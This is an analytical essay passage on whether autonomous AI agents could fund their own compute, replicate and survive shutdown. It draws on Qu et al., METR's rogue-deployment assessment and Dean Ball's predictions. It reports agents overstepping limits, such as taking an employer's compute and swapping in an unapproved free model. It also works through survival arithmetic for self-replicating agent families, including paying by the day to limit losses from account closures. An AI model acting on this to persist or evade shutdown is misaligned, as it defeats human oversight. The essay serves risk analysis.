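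## Whether an agent could earn enough to keep its compute

An agent that gets GPUs by fraud usually loses them once the bills go unpaid. To keep its compute for longer, it needs a steady income or someone willing to keep paying. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examine what it would take for an agent to support itself. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that gets the resources for its own operation and can keep running without human participation. They consider such agents a near-term possibility, but concede there is little evidence of today's agents supporting themselves for long.

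Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence. At Level 1, an agent can use tools and carry out long tasks, but a human sponsor supplies its accounts, compute and money and can stop it by taking them away. A Level 2 agent controls its own funds and earns enough to cover its costs, but it still depends on one host or account. A Level 3 agent can start copies of itself elsewhere, so losing one machine no longer ends it. A Level 4 agent can also rewrite its own tools and strategies when a platform changes its rules or it loses a source of income.

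An agent need not reach these levels in order. Roland Bewick's OpenClaw agent rented a server and started a second agent on it, which is a Level 3 skill, but it almost certainly spent money that a person had provided. Showing that an agent has a steady income takes months, much longer than the afternoon in which it can demonstrate copying.

Qu and colleagues envisage an agent that receives payments into its own cryptocurrency wallet and spends them on model access and servers. Once it had saved enough, it would rent another machine and install a copy of itself, which would start earning too. Each copy could keep its own money, all copies could share a wallet with the developer, or each could send the developer part of its surplus. Qu and colleagues expect that the last two arrangements, which pay the developer, will appear first. These would give people a reason to launch such agents, but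 would also leave a trail of payments that investigators could follow. With a shared wallet, the developer could hinder the agents by withdrawing the money.

### The survival condition

An agent is self-funding, according to Qu and colleagues, when its expected revenue over some period at least covers its costs:

expected revenue ≥ model + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts.

One agent reportedly published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Another system, MiniMax M2.5, reportedly costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations, or $168 a week. An agent that matched both figures would have $32 a week left after paying for compute. But the figures come from different systems, and the $200 comes from a single report about a single week.

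The formula doesn't include what an agent loses when a company closes its account, which is a serious risk for a customer without a legal identity. For each copy, the full condition is

income > compute + model access + losses from closed accounts.

If the blogging agent kept up its pace for 30 days, it would earn $857. The table shows what a copy would have left each month with an income of $857, $200 or an invented $3,000, before any losses from closed accounts. The scaffold costs $200 for model access and $5 for a small server.

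| What the copy runs on | Monthly cost | Left from $200 | Left from $857 | Left from $3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold with bought model access | $205 | −$5 | $652 | $2,795 |
| Compressed Qwen3-32B on a 24 GB card | $115 | $85 | $742 | $2,885 |
| Qwen3-32B on one H100 | $1,973 | −$1,773 | −$1,116 | $1,027 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of 64 copies on eight B300s | $639 | −$439 | $218 | $2,361 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, alone on eight B300s | $40,896 | −$40,696 | −$40,039 | −$37,896 |

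An income of $857 easily covers the cost of a scaffold but only about 2% of the rent for a machine that can run Kimi K3.1 Pro. The compressed small model is the cheapest option, but it would probably also earn the least, because a weaker model can do less of the work that people pay for.

Sharing a machine makes Kimi K3.1 Pro affordable only if enough copies find work. If each working copy earned $857, 48 of the 64 would need work to cover the rent. They would also compete with each other. If all 64 wrote blog posts at the original agent's pace, they would publish 128,000 a week, and it is hard to believe that each post would still bring in ten cents.

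### How closed accounts change the result

Suppose that an agent keeps two weeks' rent as prepaid credit, and the provider keeps the credit when it closes the account. The account has to last long enough for the agent's surplus to replace that money:

days needed = 14 × monthly cost ÷ (monthly income − monthly cost).

For the 64 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro earning $857 each, this is

14 × 639 ÷ 218 ≈ 41 days.

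If each copy earned $3,000, four days would be enough. A scaffold earning $857 would need between four and five days. An agent's profit margin therefore matters more than the size of its compute bill.

In the human frauds, accounts lasted from a day or two for PurpleUrchin's GitHub projects up to three months for Ho Jun Jia's AWS account. An agent that pays its bills gives the provider less reason to investigate, so its accounts might last much longer.

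The 41 days also determine whether the agents can multiply. Qu and colleagues write that a family of copies persists if it can start new ones faster than others take them down. In this example, a machine takes 41 days to save the two weeks' rent needed for another. If machines last 82 days on average, each pays for two successors and their number grows. If they last 20 days, most are shut down before paying for a replacement, and the family shrinks once its savings run out.

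An agent could reduce its losses by paying for one day at a time, which would cut the 41 days to about three. It would then lose little money when a provider closed its account, but it would still have to find another seller that would accept it. The formula also leaves out any cost of opening the new account.

The companies that pay the agent can also close its accounts. If a blogging platform withheld two weeks' earnings from all 64 copies, the copies would lose $25,600, compared with about $19,100 if the GPU provider kept two weeks' rent. They would need 55 days to make up the lost earnings.

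### What agents have earned

Agents have done poorly in the few published tests that gave them a business to run. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes one in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had internet access, $5,000 and four days to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of its four runs. Four days is a short time to start a business, and many people would also have earned nothing. Still, renting eight B300s would have used up the $5,000 in less than four days. The same money would have paid for a scaffold for two years, giving the agent plenty of time for more attempts.

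80,000 Hours also describes how the company Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The AI bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then tried to sell them to customers. Its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days.

Agents have improved quickly at the work itself. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% at high effort, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

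Qu and colleagues, writing in April 2026, cited the 2.5% as evidence that agents could not yet earn a reliable living. That figure is now badly out of date. They also named three other barriers, which a higher score doesn't remove:

- No comprehensive test measures both what an agent earns and what it spends.
- Small errors early in a long task can build up until the result is useless.
- An agent that changes its own memory or strategy may get worse at things it could already do.

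### Why a test score is not an income

A higher score makes paid work more realistic. If clients pay only for acceptable work, the most an agent can afford to spend on each attempt is the price of the job multiplied by its chance of success. On a $200 job, an agent that succeeds 2.5% of the time can spend up to $5 per attempt, while one that succeeds 41.3% of the time can spend up to $82.60.

But in the test, someone else has already found the project and collected the files. A freelancer also has to find clients, persuade them, answer their questions and get paid. An agent that failed 59% of the time would quickly get bad reviews, unless it could tell which jobs to turn down. It would also need an account on a freelancing site, in somebody's name.

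Even an excellent agent could struggle to charge much, because its clients can use the same model themselves. If Claude Fable 5.2 can do a $200 job for $20 of model access, a client who knows this has little reason to pay the agent $200. The agent would have to offer something extra, such as finding work that clients didn't know they needed.

The number of agents handling money is an even weaker sign of income. Robinhood, a stockbroker, told US regulators in July 2026 that customers had opened nearly 100,000 accounts for trading by agents, with more than $100 million in them. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) points out that this is not a count of active or profitable accounts. The average account held about $1,000. An agent with that much would have to make more than 20% every month to pay for a $205-a-month scaffold from trading profits alone.

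### Agents that live on their own tokens

Some cryptocurrency projects present their agents as traders that manage money by themselves. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) closely studied ten investment agents selected from more than 1,900 AI-branded projects. Three traded with pooled funds, two used passive strategies such as lending cryptocurrency for interest, and five only gave advice or simulated trades. Yu and colleagues could not verify that any of the ten traded autonomously, because a public ledger shows a wallet's transactions but not whether a person or a program decided to make them.

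The ten projects were hand-picked and are not a representative sample, but developers of the two main platforms for such agents also told Yu and colleagues that real autonomous trading was rare. One team said language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. The finding is more credible because two of the three authors work for Pantera Capital, a cryptocurrency investor with little reason to make the sector look bad.

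The projects could also raise money by selling tokens to speculators. The tokens of the largest, ai16z, were worth $2.7 billion at their peak in January 2025, and its treasury held as much as $23 million. At late 2026 prices, that treasury could rent eight B300s for almost 47 years. By 30 November 2025 it had shrunk to $138,957, enough for about three and a half months. Another project, AIXBT, had more than 420,000 token holders but only $3,393 under management, enough to rent eight B300s for two and a half days or pay for a scaffold for 16 months.

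These amounts probably overstate what the projects could have spent. Their treasuries consisted largely of small, thinly traded tokens, whose prices would have dropped if an agent had tried to sell a lot of them at once. The agents' own tokens also fell 93% on average from their peaks. After a fall that large, an agent that had saved a year's rent in its own token at the peak would have had less than four weeks' rent left.

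Spore.fun, an experiment launched in 2024, used token sales to decide which agents could reproduce. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent could have two "children" once its token reached a fully diluted valuation of $500,000. The parent's token holders voted on what the children would be like. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) reports that the agents held their own wallets, launched tokens to pay for their operation and bred successors. Some survived and others died out.

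An agent can reach the $500,000 threshold while receiving very little money, because a fully diluted valuation is the latest price multiplied by all the tokens that will ever exist. If an agent has a billion tokens and someone buys 100,000 of them for $50, the valuation is $500,000. The agent may have received $50, or nothing if the buyer got the tokens from another speculator. Spore.fun shows that agents can attract money from speculators, but not that they can support themselves by selling useful work. People also bought the tokens and chose what the next generation would be like, so the agents relied on human help to reproduce.

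Hu and Fangting write that an agent on a blockchain cannot die, only go bankrupt, and that anyone could revive it decades later by adding money to its wallet. This reasonably describes a smart contract. But if a GPU provider deleted an agent's data for non-payment, someone could revive the agent only from a copy stored elsewhere.

Competition for money may also change how agents behave. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents sold answers to arithmetic problems, and new agents replaced those that went bankrupt. The agents evolved undesirable traits that the market had not directly rewarded. Selling arithmetic answers in a simulation is very different from running a real business, but the result suggests that agents that survive in a market may not behave as their developers intended.

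### Surviving after discovery

A self-supporting agent would also have to survive attempts to shut it down. The closest evidence comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by itself without any human's approval or knowledge. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them.

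METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

The agents were better at getting compute than at keeping it. According to 80,000 Hours, they could take roughly as much compute as the employee they worked for could use, and set up machines to run agents on it. They made worse decisions when they couldn't try something, get clear feedback and try again. An agent hiding from investigators is in that position, because one serious mistake could get it caught.

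A rogue deployment of this kind wouldn't need an income, since the AI company would be paying for the GPUs. An agent that could use a researcher's share of a large data centre might have far more compute than it could rent with its earnings, but one security team can search those machines and switch them off. An agent that rented from several unrelated sellers would have to keep paying its bills, but it would be harder to shut down completely, so METR's judgement may understate how long it could last.

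METR found that agents were mostly trying to finish hard tasks. In one case described by 80,000 Hours, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to use GPT-3.5 through an account that had run out of credit, so it searched online for a free AI model and used it instead. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. An agent that takes compute only to finish a task would have no obvious reason to support itself afterwards.

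METR's judgement may already be out of date, because it describes the agents of February and March 2026 and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. METR tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. The companies could redact private information or withdraw from the exercise without METR announcing it, although METR stands by its conclusions.

### Whether self-sustaining agents are inevitable

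Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, thinks self-sovereign agents are inevitable. He wrote about them after the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents did not try to copy their weights or find replacement compute, but he expects later agents to do both. Companies want agents that can work for a long time without help, so they will keep building the abilities an agent needs to support itself. An agent with a long-term goal may then protect its compute and money because it needs them to reach the goal. Better alignment, meaning training that makes a model's goals safer, might prevent this in some models, but nobody can impose it on every AI company.

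Ball also says he has met people, some of them well-resourced, who intend to release such agents deliberately. This may be the strongest part of his case, because an agent with a rich backer doesn't need to earn anything. Renting a machine with eight B300s costs about $491,000 a year at the lowest on-demand price, so $10 million would keep 20 of them running for a year. If the backer gave the agents the money outright, they might be as hard to stop as self-supporting agents until the money ran out.

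Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, doesn't respond directly to Ball's prediction, but objects that calling agents "rogue" makes them sound human and obscures more important issues. That is a fair complaint about the word, but it doesn't affect the economics, because a program that earns more than it spends can keep running whatever people call it. A reader who commented on Ball's essay objected to the word "inevitable", since AI companies are choosing to build these systems and could stop. This is a better objection, although all of the companies would have to stop, including those that release open-weight models.

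The poor results in business tests and METR's judgement are also evidence against Ball's position, mainly against his view that such agents will probably arrive soon. Both concern agents from early 2026 or before. None of this evidence shows that agents will never be able to support themselves.

Competition is a more lasting obstacle. Ball himself expects agents to bid down the price of online gig work until it pays only enough to keep them running. An agent would then have almost no margin to cover the loss of an account. If the 64 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro earned $700 each instead of $857, their account would have to last 147 days rather than 41. Agents that belong to companies would compete for the same jobs, and they would lose fewer accounts because a known customer is responsible for them. They could therefore charge less and still profit, which might push ownerless agents out of legal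 work altogether.

Ball expects many self-sovereign agents to turn to crime because it sometimes pays better. Competition from legitimate companies' agents would also push them toward crime, though they would still have to compete with agents run by criminals. He opposes a complete ban on self-sovereign agents partly because it would push them further toward crime. He would rather give every agent a persistent identifier, let the lawful ones trade, and freeze the assets of those that commit crimes. If sellers adopted this system, a lawful agent could keep its accounts longer and survive on a smaller margin, while a criminal agent would need to earn more to replace the accounts and money it lost.

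Ball is much less certain about how many self-sovereign agents there will be than about whether they will exist. He thinks they could either spread on an enormous scale or remain fairly rare because working alone doesn't pay. He considers the cost of compute the only limit on their replication that is intrinsic to AI, and expects most other limits to come from rules and institutions that people create.
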